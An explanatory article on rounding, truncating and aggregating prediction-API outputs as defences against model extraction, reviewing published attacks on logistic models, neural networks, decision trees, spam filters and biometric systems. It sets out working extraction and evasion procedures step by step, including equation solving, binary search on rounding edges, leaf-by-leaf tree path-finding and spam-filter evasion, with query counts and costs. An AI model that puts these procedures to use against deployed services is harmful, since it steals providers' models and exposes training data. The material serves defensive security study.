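# Rounding and aggregating the outputs of prediction APIs as a defence against model extraction

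## What a prediction API gives away, and the first proposals to round it (2005 to 2015)

A prediction API accepts an input and returns a machine-learning model's prediction. Companies use these APIs to sell access to a model while keeping the model itself hidden. Each answer still discloses a little about how the model maps inputs to outputs, and a customer who collects enough answers can rebuild the model, or something close to it. Security researchers call this model extraction. One family of defences reduces the information in each answer by rounding the numbers, returning fewer of them, or merging the predictions of several models into one reply.

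A lender might pay for access to a loan classifier. The lender sends in an applicant's income, debts and years of employment, and gets back "approve, 0.8731". "Approve" is the label, and 0.8731 is a confidence score, usually a probability, that the classifier assigns to a class. The hidden classifier is called the target model, and the model an attacker builds from its outputs is called the substitute model.

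In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) examined five early commercial services and found that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML all returned confidence scores along with labels. BigML gave scores to five decimal places and Amazon to 16 significant digits. A loan decision is unlikely to depend on the sixteenth digit, so there seems to be room to round the scores.

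### What the attacker wants

Some attackers want to stop paying per query. Others want a private copy they can study to evade a fraud detector or learn about the people in the training data. These motives call for different kinds of copy. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) named these kinds, and researchers still use the names, as in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024).

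The least demanding goal is task accuracy, which means that the substitute gives correct answers. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the substitute gives the same answer as the target, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose the loan classifier wrongly turns down many self-employed applicants. A rival lender would be happy with a substitute that lacks this fault, but someone probing the classifier for weaknesses would want the substitute to reproduce it.

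A more ambitious goal than fidelity is to recover the model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training. An attacker can recover the exact parameters of simple models, but not those of many neural networks, however many queries the attacker makes. Jagielski and colleagues explain why for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise. If everything going into one unit is multiplied by a positive number $c$ and everything coming out is divided by $c$, the network's outputs don't change. The attacker can therefore recover at most a network that behaves identically to the original on every input, which Jagielski and colleagues call functionally equivalent extraction.

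How much a restriction on outputs can achieve depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants task accuracy needs correctly labelled examples, and the provider sells correct labels. Rounding is more likely to work against an attacker trying to solve for the model's exact weights.

### What the provider can withhold

In rough order of severity, a provider can

- return full-precision scores for every class,
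- round the scores, so that they move in jumps (the gap between neighbouring values is the rounding step, 0.01 for two decimals),
- return scores for only the few most likely classes,
- return the label and nothing else, which is label-only access.

This order is only approximate, because rounding shortens each score, a top-few rule removes some scores entirely, and a provider can do both. With two classes, the top-few rule hides nothing. A lender who sees "approve, 0.8731" knows that the score for "reject" is 0.1269, because the two scores sum to 1. With a thousand classes, a top-five rule hides 995 scores.

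An API that returned only labels would withhold scores that honest customers use. The lender might approve automatically above 0.95, send anything between 0.60 and 0.95 to a loan officer, and move those thresholds when defaults rise. The label "approve" alone doesn't distinguish a near-certain applicant from a marginal one. Rounding depends on applications needing only coarser scores, which Tramèr and colleagues state as a possibility. Two decimals would be enough for this lender, though later researchers found applications that tolerate rounding less well.

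### Counting the bits

Some simple arithmetic puts a limit on what rounding can do. Let the loan classifier be a logistic model with 40 input features. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}$$

That makes 41 unknown parameters, which is also the average for the two-class logistic models that Tramèr and colleagues attacked. If the attacker wants each parameter to 20 bits of precision, or about six decimal digits, the API has to supply $41 \times 20 = 820$ bits.

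An answer that can take $V$ values carries at most $\log_2 V$ bits, so the attacker needs at least $820 / \log_2 V$ queries. A two-class score given to five decimals can take 100,001 values, from 0.00000 to 1.00000.

| What the API returns | Possible values | Most bits per answer | Fewest queries for 820 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score to five decimals | 100,001 | 16.61 | 50 |
| Score to three decimals | 1,001 | 9.97 | 83 |
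| Score to two decimals | 101 | 6.66 | 124 |
| Score to one decimal | 11 | 3.46 | 238 |
| Label only | 2 | 1 | 820 |

Each decimal that the provider drops removes about 3.3 bits of information from each answer. Going from five decimals to two multiplies the minimum number of queries by about 2.5, and going from five decimals to labels alone multiplies it by about 16. Ten times as many parameters would multiply every figure in the last column by roughly ten but leave these ratios unchanged. At Google's minimum price in 2016, \$0.50 per 1,000 queries, 820 queries cost 41 cents.

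These figures are lower bounds on the number of queries an attacker needs, and real attacks may need far more. An answer carries its maximum number of bits only if all possible values are equally likely. If 95% of the attacker's made-up applicants come back "approve", each label carries about 0.29 bits on average. A careful attacker can get more from each label with adaptive queries, which are chosen using earlier answers so that the two labels are as close to equally likely as possible. The figures also don't account for computation, since the answers may determine the parameters without anyone having a practical way to work them out.

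The minimum number of queries could also be lower, because the 820 bits assume an attacker who starts with no knowledge and wants 20-bit precision for each parameter. Ten bits per parameter would halve the requirement, to 25 queries with five decimals, 62 with two decimals and 410 with labels alone. An attacker who already has similar loan applications may need even fewer.

The label row also needs a small correction. Doubling all the weights and the constant changes no applicant's approval or rejection, so labels reveal only the 40 ratios between the parameters, not their overall scale. The strict minimum for that row is therefore 800. An attacker who cares only about approvals and rejections doesn't need the scale.

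A label can carry only one bit when there are two classes, but almost ten bits when there are 1,000, which is more than a two-class score rounded to two decimals. A "label only" restriction on a large image classifier is therefore weaker than the phrase suggests.

### Learning a spam filter from its verdicts

Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005) described an attack on linear classifiers that comes reasonably near the label-only floor, a decade before anyone proposed rounding as a defence for machine-learning APIs. The attacker is a spammer who starts with one message that a filter blocks and one that it lets through. The spammer can send test messages to an account behind the filter, but sees only which ones arrive. Some wording makes the best sales pitch, and any change to it weakens the pitch, so the spammer looks for the strongest version that gets through. Lowd and Meek said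 explicitly that they were not aiming for a perfect model of the filter.

When the features are continuous quantities, though, their method for finding that version goes by way of the weights:

1. Start from the blocked input and change its features one at a time to match the permitted input. At some point the verdict flips. The feature that changed last must have a non-zero weight, and since only ratios matter, the attacker can set the size of that weight to 1.
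2. Run a binary search along that feature to find a point just on the permitted side of the boundary, then step one unit further in. The attacker now has an input at a known distance from the boundary.
3. From that input, push each other feature up or down until the verdict flips, and pin down the flip by binary search. If a feature has to move by $t$, its weight has size $1/t$.

Each halving in a binary search takes one query and yields about one bit, so the number of queries per weight grows only with the logarithm of the precision, which is consistent with the counting argument. When Tramèr and colleagues later ran the attack on their logistic models, it took about 2,050 queries on average, the same order of magnitude as 820.

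Real spam filters mostly use yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, and binary search doesn't work on these. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given feature can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. A spammer can still evade the filter with an attack that starts from a permitted message and looks at the changes separating it from the original spam. The attack repeatedly undoes changes, or replaces two with one, as long as the result still passes the filter. Lowd and Meek showed that when all changes are weighted equally, the final message has at most twice the minimum number of changes needed to pass.

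They tested the attack on two filters trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages, running it 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. Across these combinations, the median disguise required between 10 and 34 word changes, and more than half of the disguises were within 17% of the optimum. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000. These figures exclude runs in which the search never found a feature to start from, which made up 16.3% of runs for one filter and 27.6% for the other.

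Researchers already knew in 2005 that even the least detailed output leaks information about the model. The result for yes-or-no features is more worrying for a provider, because evasion succeeded even though learning the filter completely is computationally infeasible in that setting.

### Rounding against model inversion

The proposal to round the scores of machine-learning APIs came from research on a different attack, model inversion, which uses a model's scores to reconstruct information about its training data. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart studied this attack in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015). In their most vivid example, they trained face-recognition classifiers on photographs of 40 people and then, given only a person's name, tried to produce a picture of that person.

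The attack searches for the image that gets the highest score for the name. It starts from a blank image, works out which small change to each pixel would raise the score, makes those changes, and repeats. An attacker who has the model can compute the changes directly, but one who has only the API must estimate them by altering pixels slightly and checking how the score changes. Each estimate takes on the order of 20,000 queries for images of 10,304 pixels. Against the simplest of three classifiers, a softmax model (the many-class version of the logistic model above), the estimates produced images that looked identical to those from the direct method. Online workers who were shown the direct method's reconstructions from that classifier picked the right person out of a line-up up to 87% of the time.

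An attacker who nudges pixels to estimate their effect on the score needs to see very small differences. If a nudge shifts the score by 0.00002 and the API rounds to the nearest 0.01, the reported score usually does not change, and the attacker concludes that the pixel is irrelevant. Fredrikson and colleagues, who called rounding a "simple-but-effective countermeasure", tested it on the softmax model with steps of 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. At 0.05 the attack no longer produced a recognisable face, and at 0.1 it produced no image.

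The evidence for that is thin. They presented the outcome as a row of reconstructed images, without repeating the line-up test, and did not report how much less useful the rounded scores were to an honest user. The rounding steps that clearly worked were also coarse, since a step of 0.05 leaves only 21 possible values for a score. They attacked the rounded scores with the method they had designed for unrounded ones, and acknowledged that they had not yet evaluated whether inversion attacks could adapt.

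An attacker could also get round the defence by first extracting a substitute model. Inversion by nudging needs fine differences in the scores at one point after another, and the attacker can compute these on the substitute at full precision, with no further queries. Tramèr and colleagues did this in 2016 with the same kind of 40-person softmax model. They trained a substitute on the answers to 41,216 queries and recovered all 40 faces from it, using about a twentieth of the queries that direct inversion would have taken. Their scores were unrounded, so the experiment does not show that rounding fails here. But it does mean that rounding protects the faces only if it also prevents extraction, and Fredrikson and colleagues had not examined whether it does.

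Biometrics researchers had already faced much of this problem. A face-recognition system compares a new image with a stored template, a compact record of a person's features, and computes a match score. An attacker who sees the score can start with any face, make small alterations, and keep those that raise the score, gradually bringing the image closer to the stored person's features. In 2001 the BioAPI consortium, an industry standards group, recommended returning scores only in discrete steps. Adler (2003), in *Can images be regenerated from biometric templates?*, quotes the claim in the consortium's specification that this "eliminates this method of attack".

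The defence failed against an adaptive attack, meaning one redesigned with knowledge of the defence. Adler (2004), in *Images Can Be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data*, split the image into quarters. Before testing alterations to one quarter, his program added just enough noise to the opposite quarter to lower the score to just below a step. A slight improvement then raised the score past the step and changed the rounded output. The method resembles Lowd and Meek's search for the boundary. Rounding hides most small changes in the score but reveals those that cross a step, and an attacker who picks the inputs can bring the score close to a step.

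Adler ran the program on five faces against commercial software. He measured success by the confidence that the reconstructed image and the template belonged to the same person. In a representative run with almost unrounded scores, this confidence rose from 0.229 to 0.998. At his coarsest setting, where one step could shift the confidence by as much as 10.6 percentage points, it still reached 0.978. Rounding gave some protection, because the confidence rose more slowly and the result would not have fooled a system set to accept 1% of impostors. Adler noted that steps this large also deprive legitimate software of much of the information in the score.

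Biometric systems that return only "accept" or "reject" resisted attack for longer. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) describes an attack that recovers the template, and from it a facial image, using only whether each login attempt succeeds, provided the attacker can submit enough attempts.

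## The 2016 experiments on logistic models: full scores, rounded scores and labels only

Tramèr and colleagues presented their attacks at the USENIX Security conference in August 2016, the year after Fredrikson and colleagues proposed rounding. They attacked models that returned full scores, then models that returned rounded scores or only labels. The effect of each restriction is easiest to see in logistic models, because full scores turn extraction into a set of linear equations, and the effect of rounding on those equations can be worked out with a little calculus.

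### Solving for the weights

Anyone can reverse the squeeze that turns a logistic model's weighted total, $w \cdot x + \beta$, into a score. If $p$ is the score, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta$$

The left-hand side is called the logit of the score. The attacker chose $x$ and can calculate the logit from $p$, so each answer gives a linear equation in which only the weights and the constant are unknown. A model with $d$ features has $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ queries determine them all if the equations are independent (none follows from the others). Random inputs almost always give independent equations.

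Suppose the loan classifier has two features, income and debt, both measured relative to the average applicant. The attacker sends the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and receives the scores 0.3775, 0.8176 and 0.1824, whose logits are −0.5, 1.5 and −1.5. So the constant is −0.5, the weight on income is 2 and the weight on debt is −1, and the attacker has recovered the whole model after three queries.

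Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on models they had trained on six two-class data sets. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Each substitute gave the same label as its target on every input they tested, and the probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. One target was trained on about 34,000 census records to predict income, and 109 queries were enough to copy it, because the number of queries needed depends on the number of features and not on the amount of training data. At Google's prices, each attack would have cost less than ten cents. The attacker can also write all the queries in advance and send them as a single batch.

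The average of 41 queries is below the 50-query minimum that the counting argument gives for scores with five decimals. That minimum does not apply here, because these scores were unrounded and each carried more than 17 bits.

Choosing inputs more cleverly wouldn't reduce the number of queries needed below $d+1$. *Finite-Query Coherent Projection of Black-Box Conditional Predictions* (2026) proves that for an attacker with $B$ exact answers about a logistic model with $m$ unknowns, the minimum worst-case expected error is proportional to $(m-B)/(m+2)$, even when each query depends on the earlier answers. With 41 unknowns, this factor is 0.95 before any queries, 0.49 after 20 and zero after 41.

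The same equations still work on models in public use. Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues (2026), in *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models*, attacked LORIS, a logistic regression that predicts whether a cancer patient will respond to immunotherapy and is available to the public on a US government website. They recovered its parameters from the scores on the web page, then identified with high confidence which groups of patients its makers had trained it on. The code and data behind LORIS are public, so the researchers could check both results. A hospital that publishes such a model may not care who copies the weights, but it probably does care whether someone can identify the patient groups in its training data.

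### More classes and a hidden layer

With more than two classes, a logistic model has a set of weights for every class. In a softmax model the scores are

$$f_i(x) = \frac{e^{w_i \cdot x + \beta_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot x + \beta_j}}$$

and each query yields one equation per class. The equations are no longer linear, so Tramèr and colleagues solved them numerically. They searched for the weights whose predicted scores came closest to the observed ones, which is nearly the same calculation as training a logistic model in the first place. Ordinary training software needs only small changes to do it.

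They used the same method on a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units and on a one-vs-rest model, which trains a separate two-class model for each class and then rescales the scores to sum to 1. All three targets predicted one of five classes from the census data.

| Target model | Unknown parameters | Queries | Agreement on test inputs | Agreement on random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
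| Softmax | 530 | 265 | 99.96% | 99.75% |
| Softmax | 530 | 530 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| One-vs-rest | 530 | 265 | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| One-vs-rest | 530 | 530 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Neural network | 2,225 | 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| Neural network | 2,225 | 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| Neural network | 2,225 | 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| Neural network | 2,225 | 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

Half as many queries as unknowns are nearly enough to extract the softmax model, because each answer contains five scores. In principle, the attacker needs only 106 exact answers, one more than the number of features, to determine everything that affects the output, because the logarithm of the ratio between two softmax scores is linear in the weights.

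The neural network is harder to solve for because the search for its weights can settle on a solution that fits fairly well but isn't the best one. Extra equations make that less likely. Across all their multiclass data sets, Tramèr and colleagues needed an average of 260 queries to copy a logistic model perfectly, and 5,410 to make a copy of a neural network that agreed with it on more than 99.9% of inputs. With 54,100 queries, they found no disagreements.

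These attacks assume that the attacker knows what type of model is behind the API, but an attacker who guesses wrong can still succeed by using more queries. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the 530-parameter softmax model as if it were a neural network with 1,000 hidden units, they used ten times as many queries (5,300) and reached 99.5% agreement on labels. An attacker who is unsure can also collect one set of answers, fit several types of model to it, and keep the one that best predicts answers held back from the fitting.

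Solving the equations for kernel logistic regression, an unusual type of model, reveals training data directly. The model stores some of its training examples and scores a new input by its similarity to them, so the stored examples are among the unknowns. Tramèr and colleagues built such a model from 20 images of handwritten digits, solved 50,000 equations for its 1,490 unknowns, and recovered images that clearly revealed individual training digits. None of the commercial services offered this kind of model.

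### Amazon's service

Textbook logistic regression computes a score from numeric inputs. By default, Amazon's service first sorted each numeric feature into bins holding equal shares of the training data, and gave the model yes-or-no features recording which bin the value fell into. It also turned categories such as occupation into yes-or-no features. Customers couldn't see these conversions, and an attacker who doesn't know the bins can't write down the equations for the model's weights.

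Tramèr and colleagues found the bins by varying one feature at a time and looking for the values at which the score jumped, since a jump means that the input has crossed into a bin with a different weight. They then sent queries with only one feature filled in. Amazon accepted these incomplete inputs and set everything derived from the missing features to zero, so each query gave an equation with a single unknown weight.

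The researchers attacked only models in their own accounts. Copying a ten-class digit recogniser with binning switched off took 650 queries and cost seven cents. Copying three other models with the default settings took 278, 644 and 1,485 queries, and the most expensive of these cost 15 cents. All four copies matched their targets on every input tested. The bin edges also have some value to an attacker because they reveal how the private training data are distributed.

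Amazon's documentation only partly described the feature processing. Tramèr and colleagues guessed the missing details, then tested their guesses by attempting an extraction and checking whether the copy matched the original model.

### What rounding does to an equation

If rounding shifts the score by $e$, the logit shifts by roughly $e$ times the slope of the logit curve:

$$\text{error in the equation} \approx \frac{e}{p(1-p)}$$

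The denominator is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals 0.25, and shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. Rounding to two decimals moves a score by at most 0.005, which causes an error of at most 0.02 in the equation at $p = 0.5$. Near 0 and 1, the same change in the score causes a much larger error. For example, a reported 0.99 could stand for any score from 0.985 to 0.995, and the logits of those two values are 4.18 and 5.29.

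| Reported score | Possible logits with two decimals | Possible logits with three decimals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.020 to 0.020 | −0.002 to 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 2.143 to 2.254 | 2.192 to 2.203 |
| 0.99 | 4.18 to 5.29 | 4.55 to 4.65 |
| 1 | anything above 5.29 | anything above 7.60 |

Rounding protects a model better when most of its scores are close to 0 or 1. If most made-up applicants score 0.00 or 1.00 after rounding, most of the attacker's queries yield no usable equation. An attacker who notices this will choose inputs that score near 0.5.

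Rounding only slightly reduces the accuracy of the attack on the two-feature loan classifier. The three scores become 0.38, 0.82 and 0.18. An attacker who solves the equations as if these were exact gets a constant of −0.490 and weights of 2.006 and −1.027, compared with true values of −0.5, 2 and −1.

More queries improve on this. A rounded score of 0.50 confines the weights to those for which $w \cdot x + \beta$ lies between −0.02 and 0.02. Each different input adds another pair of limits that the true weights must satisfy, so the range of possible weights keeps narrowing. The attacker can also fit one set of weights to all the equations, so that upward and downward rounding errors partly cancel. If the errors behave like independent random draws, four times as many queries halve the error in the weights, and each further correct digit takes a hundred times as many queries. The inputs have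 to differ, because a fixed rounding rule gives the same answer every time for the same input.

Attackers have a method that needs far fewer queries than that. Without it, they would need many queries to reach high precision, and rounding would be a respectable defence.

### Searching for the rounding edges

Suppose one made-up applicant gets a score of 0.62 and another, slightly richer, gets 0.63. Somewhere between them is an applicant for whom the rounded score switches. At that point the hidden score is exactly 0.625, and therefore

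$$w \cdot x + \beta = \ln\frac{0.625}{0.375} = 0.5108$$

The right-hand side has no rounding error, because the rounding rule fixes 0.625 exactly and the attacker can calculate with it to any number of digits. The only uncertainty is where the switch happens, and each query halves it. The attacker tests the applicant halfway between the two, sees whether the score is 0.62 or 0.63, and repeats the test on the half that contains the switch.

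The logits of the two starting applicants differ by at most 0.085. After halving the gap between them 17 times, the attacker knows the switching point closely enough that the equation's error is less than a millionth. A model with 41 unknowns needs 41 such equations, which take about 700 queries, plus a few more to find each starting pair. At Google's 2016 minimum price, 700 queries cost about 35 cents.

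Rounding scores to one decimal place instead of two adds less than a fifth to the number of queries the attacker needs. With one decimal, the attacker might start from neighbouring scores of 0.6 and 0.7, whose logits can differ by as much as 0.90. Narrowing that gap to less than a millionth takes 20 halvings instead of 17, which raises the total from about 700 queries to 820.

An attacker can search for each boundary where the score changes from one rounded value to the next. Rounding a two-class score to two decimals creates 100 of these boundaries, and rounding to one decimal creates ten. Label-only access leaves one, at a score of 0.5, where $w \cdot x + \beta = 0$. Lowd and Meek searched for this boundary in 2005. Adler's attack on stepped biometric scores also relied on the boundaries between steps.

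Labels reveal only one edge, the dividing line between approval and rejection. The attacker can use it to learn which applicants the lender accepts, but not the overall scale of the weights, which is needed to work out how confident the model is about them. A second edge fixes the scale, so even scores rounded to one decimal are enough to recover the complete model.

The gap between random queries and repeated halving also appears in the theory of learning and measurement. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) treats extraction as active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples to have labelled. Its simplest illustration is a single threshold on a line. To locate the threshold with error $\varepsilon$, a learner who receives random labelled points needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ of them, while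 one who repeatedly halves the interval needs on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ queries. For an error of one part in a million, that is about a million points or 20 queries. In signal processing, *Exponential decay of reconstruction error from binary measurements of sparse signals* (2014) gives a similar result for measurements that record only whether a quantity is above or below a threshold. With fixed thresholds, the error can't shrink faster than in inverse proportion to the number of measurements, but with adaptively chosen thresholds it can shrink exponentially. An attacker can't move a provider's thresholds but can get much the same effect by changing the input.

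The search requires the attacker to be able to adjust some feature finely enough to approach the edge. If every feature is a yes-or-no answer, or if the service sorts numbers into bins as Amazon did, the hidden score moves in jumps and may never come near 0.625. The attacker then has to rely on fitting many inexact equations.

Tramèr and colleagues did not run this search against rounded scores, so they tested rounding against an attack that did not use the edges. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja later built an attack on small neural networks that relies on the regular spacing of such edges (*Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*).

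### What rounding did in the 2016 tests

Tramèr and colleagues rounded every class score from their multiclass softmax models to between two and five decimals and ran the equation-solving attack unchanged. Rounding to four or five decimals made no difference to the attack's success. BigML already reported five decimals, so its rounding gave these models no protection. The substitutes made more errors at three decimals and more still at two, but they remained far more faithful than those from the best label-only attack.

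The derivation above makes this unsurprising. With scores rounded to four decimals, the error in an equation near $p = 0.5$ is at most 0.0002. The graph plots the share of test inputs on which the target and the substitute give different labels. An error that small changes the label only of inputs lying almost exactly on the boundary between two classes, and few inputs lie there. In their experiments with labels alone, Tramèr and colleagues noticed that their substitutes disagreed with the targets less often on test data than on random inputs, and inferred that real examples tend to lie well away from the boundaries.

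"No effect" therefore refers to the predicted labels. When scores were rounded to four decimals, the recovered weights must have been slightly wrong, and anyone who wanted the exact weights would have had to do more work. That error doesn't matter to an attacker who wants to stop paying for predictions.

The experiment covers only softmax models, so it doesn't show how rounding affects the small neural networks, whose equations were already harder to solve. The results are also averaged over data sets, although by the error formula rounding should have caused larger extraction errors for very confident models than for less confident ones. Neither limitation is much evidence for the defence, since the experiment used the naive attack, which still clearly succeeded with scores rounded to two decimals.

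Ten years later, the theory is still incomplete. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues proposed a protection for clinical models that first sorts the scores into as few as two bins. They left for future work a bound on how much an attacker can recover for a given number of bins.

### What labels alone cost the attacker

The remaining step is to return only labels, without scores. This stops both equation solving and the method that uncovered Amazon's bins. Tramèr and colleagues tried four attacks that work from labels.

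One was Lowd and Meek's search along each feature for the point where the label flips. The other three collected labelled inputs and trained a substitute on them, and differed only in how they chose the inputs. Uniform retraining picks them at random. Line-search retraining uses repeated halving to find inputs near the target's boundary. Adaptive retraining works in rounds:

1. Query a batch of random inputs and train a substitute on the labels.
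2. Find new inputs about which the substitute is least certain, which are those near its own boundary.
3. Query those, add the answers to the training set, and train again.
4. Repeat until the query budget runs out.

On two-class logistic models, the Lowd–Meek attack needed about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, roughly 50 times as many as equation solving. Adaptive retraining needed 827 queries on average to produce a substitute that agreed with the target on over 99% of inputs. Adaptive retraining worked better when queries were scarce, but the Lowd–Meek attack was clearly more efficient when there were enough queries for a proper search along every feature.

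The Lowd–Meek average is two and a half times the counting minimum of 820 labels, which assumes 20 bits per parameter. At 50 queries per parameter, it is respectable for a general-purpose method. Adaptive retraining used 827 queries, which is close to that minimum only by coincidence, because agreement on 99% of inputs requires far fewer than 20 bits per parameter. A rough calculation, which assumes that inputs are spread evenly in all directions, gives about five bits per parameter and a minimum of about 200 queries. Adaptive retraining used about four times this estimate.

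Chandrasekaran and colleagues later narrowed the gap with active-learning algorithms whose query count grows roughly as $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$, the same form as the counting bound. They extracted most of their linear classifiers from labels with nine cents' worth of Amazon queries, or about 900 queries at the listed price.

Adaptive retraining has another advantage over the Lowd–Meek attack. The Lowd–Meek attack has to vary each feature smoothly, so it fails when the service converts categories into yes-or-no features behind the API. Tramèr and colleagues restricted adaptive retraining to inputs converted in this way and saw no major loss of accuracy.

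Labels cost the attacker more on other models:

| Target model | Average queries with full scores | Average queries with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic | 41 (perfect agreement) | 827 (over 99% agreement) |
| Multiclass logistic | 260 (perfect agreement) | 26,000 (over 99.9%) |
| Neural network, 20 hidden units | 5,410 (over 99.9%) | 108,200 (99.16% on test inputs, 98.24% on random inputs) |
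| Support-vector machine with RBF kernel | returns no scores | 2,050 (over 99%) |

A multiclass model has a boundary between each pair of neighbouring classes, and an attacker has to locate all of them. Adaptive retraining was again the best strategy. Line searches did no better than random inputs, possibly because the attacker had to divide the searches among so many boundaries. Extracting the largest model, the ten-class digit recogniser, took 65,000 queries.

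On the neural networks, neither boundary-seeking strategy did much better than random inputs, at least for the numbers of queries tested. The networks' decision boundaries curve, so an attacker can't infer a whole boundary from a few points on it. The label-only attack used twenty times as many queries as the attack with scores and produced a less faithful copy.

Support-vector machines are a useful comparison because they produce no probabilities to round or withhold. Adaptive retraining still exceeded 99% agreement on one with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which has a curved boundary. Chandrasekaran and colleagues later modified the retraining method and reported improvements of between 5 and 224 times on kernel machines, so the 2016 figure reflects the attack used more than how well these models resist extraction.

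The extra queries deter some attackers more than others, depending on their motive. At Google's minimum price, the label-only attacks cost about 41 cents for a two-class logistic model, \$13 for a multiclass one and \$54 for a small neural network. Someone trying to get past an intrusion detector would readily pay any of these amounts. A customer who only wants to avoid fees would save money by attacking the neural network only if they expected to make more than 108,200 predictions, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that the attack would be cheaper than using the API honestly.

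## Decision trees: where rounding helped most, and how far (2016 to 2026)

A decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of tests. A lender's tree might first test whether an applicant earns more than 30,000 a year, then test debts on one branch and years of employment on the other. Each path ends at a leaf, which holds a label and a confidence score, and every applicant who reaches that leaf gets the same label and score.

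Equation solving fails on a decision tree because the score stays constant until an input such as income crosses a threshold, then jumps. The score depends on how many of the training examples at a leaf had that leaf's label, so a score of 0.8731 gives the attacker no equation for the thresholds.

The score still helps tell leaves apart. If one applicant gets "approve, 0.8731" and another gets "approve, 0.8694", they must have reached different leaves. Tramèr and colleagues used the label and score together as a leaf identifier in what they called a path-finding attack.

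### From leaf to leaf

They illustrated the attack on a small tree with two features: Size, a number from 0 to 100, and Color, which can be red, blue, green, yellow or orange.

1. Send a red input of Size 50 and note the identifier. Call this leaf 2.
2. Keep the colour red and set Size to 0, then to 100. The identifier changes both times, so the tree must split on Size somewhere on each side of 50.
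3. Find the splits by repeated halving. They turn out to be at 40 and 60, so leaf 2 covers red inputs with Size above 40 and up to 60.
4. Put Size back to 50 and try the other colours. Blue and green each give a new identifier. Yellow and orange give a third new one between them, so the tree treats those two colours alike here.
5. Keep one input for each new identifier and repeat the process from there, until no unexplored leaves remain.

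Locating one threshold to within 0.001 on this scale takes 17 halvings.

The attack reaches every leaf if no two leaves share an identifier. Suppose it missed one, and take the reached leaf whose path follows the missing leaf's path furthest down the tree. The two paths split at a test on some feature. When the attacker varied that feature, the identifier must have changed, which revealed a leaf on the other side of the test. That leaf's path follows the missing leaf's path further than the chosen leaf's path does, which is a contradiction.

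For a tree with $m$ leaves, the number of queries is at most on the order of

$$m\left(d_{\text{cat}}\,k + d_{\text{cont}}\,m\log_2\frac{b}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

Here $d_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of categorical features, each with $k$ possible values, and $d_{\text{cont}}$ is the number of numeric features, each with range $b$. The attacker locates thresholds to precision $\varepsilon$.

BigML's API allowed a faster version of the attack because it accepted inputs with missing features. An input that reached a test on a missing feature stopped there, and the API returned that internal node's label and score. The API also listed every feature that was in the input or on its path. An attacker could therefore send a blank input to learn which feature the first test used, vary that feature alone to find the threshold, and work down the tree one layer at a time.

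Tramèr and colleagues tried both versions on eight trees from BigML's public gallery, which they downloaded and queried locally. Six were classification trees and two, Medical Cover and Bitcoin Price, were regression trees, which return a number instead of a label. In the agreement columns, the first figure is for test data and the second for random inputs.

| Tree | Leaves | Distinct identifiers | Queries, complete inputs | Agreement | Queries, incomplete inputs | Agreement |
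|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Tax Patterns | 318 | 318 | 101,057 | 100% / 100% | 29,609 | 100% / 100% |
| Steak Survey | 193 | 28 | 3,652 | 92.45% / 86.40% | 4,013 | 100% / 100% |
| GSS Survey | 159 | 113 | 7,434 | 99.98% / 99.61% | 2,752 | 100% / 99.65% |
| Email Importance | 109 | 55 | 12,888 | 99.13% / 99.90% | 4,081 | 99.81% / 99.99% |
| Email Spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 | 87.20% / 100% | 21,808 | 99.70% / 100% |
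| German Credit | 26 | 25 | 1,722 | 100% / 100% | 1,150 | 100% / 100% |
| Medical Cover | 49 | 49 | 5,966 | 100% / 100% | 1,788 | 100% / 100% |
| Bitcoin Price | 155 | 155 | 31,956 | 100% / 100% | 7,390 | 100% / 100% |

Incomplete inputs cut the number of queries by a factor of 1.5 to 4.3 on seven of the eight trees. The Steak Survey tree is the exception only because the attack with complete inputs stopped after reaching a fraction of the leaves.

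They also ran the attack online, training a tree on the German Credit data, putting it behind BigML's paid interface, and using a second account to extract an exact description of its paths. With incomplete inputs, this took 1,150 queries and about ten and a half minutes, most of it spent waiting for replies. BigML's minimum charge for that many queries ranged from 12 cents to \$5.75, depending on the subscription, and the tree's owner could add a fee.

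### How rounding hides a split

Suppose two neighbouring leaves are both labelled "approve", with scores of 0.8731 and 0.8694, and are split at an income of 40,000. If the API rounds scores to three decimals, they become 0.873 and 0.869, and the attacker can still find the split. Rounding to two decimals makes both 0.87, so an attacker who raises the income past 40,000 keeps seeing "approve, 0.87" and records one leaf instead of two.

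Merging these two leaves does not itself affect an attacker who only wants labels, since both approve, but it can cause the attacker to miss other leaves that the hidden one would have led to. For example, the tree might test debts only above 40,000, approving applicants with small debts (the leaf with 0.8694) and rejecting those with large debts. An attacker who doesn't know about the split has no reason to start a new search above it, and may never discover the test on debts. The attack can sometimes recover by reaching the same region from another leaf with a different score.

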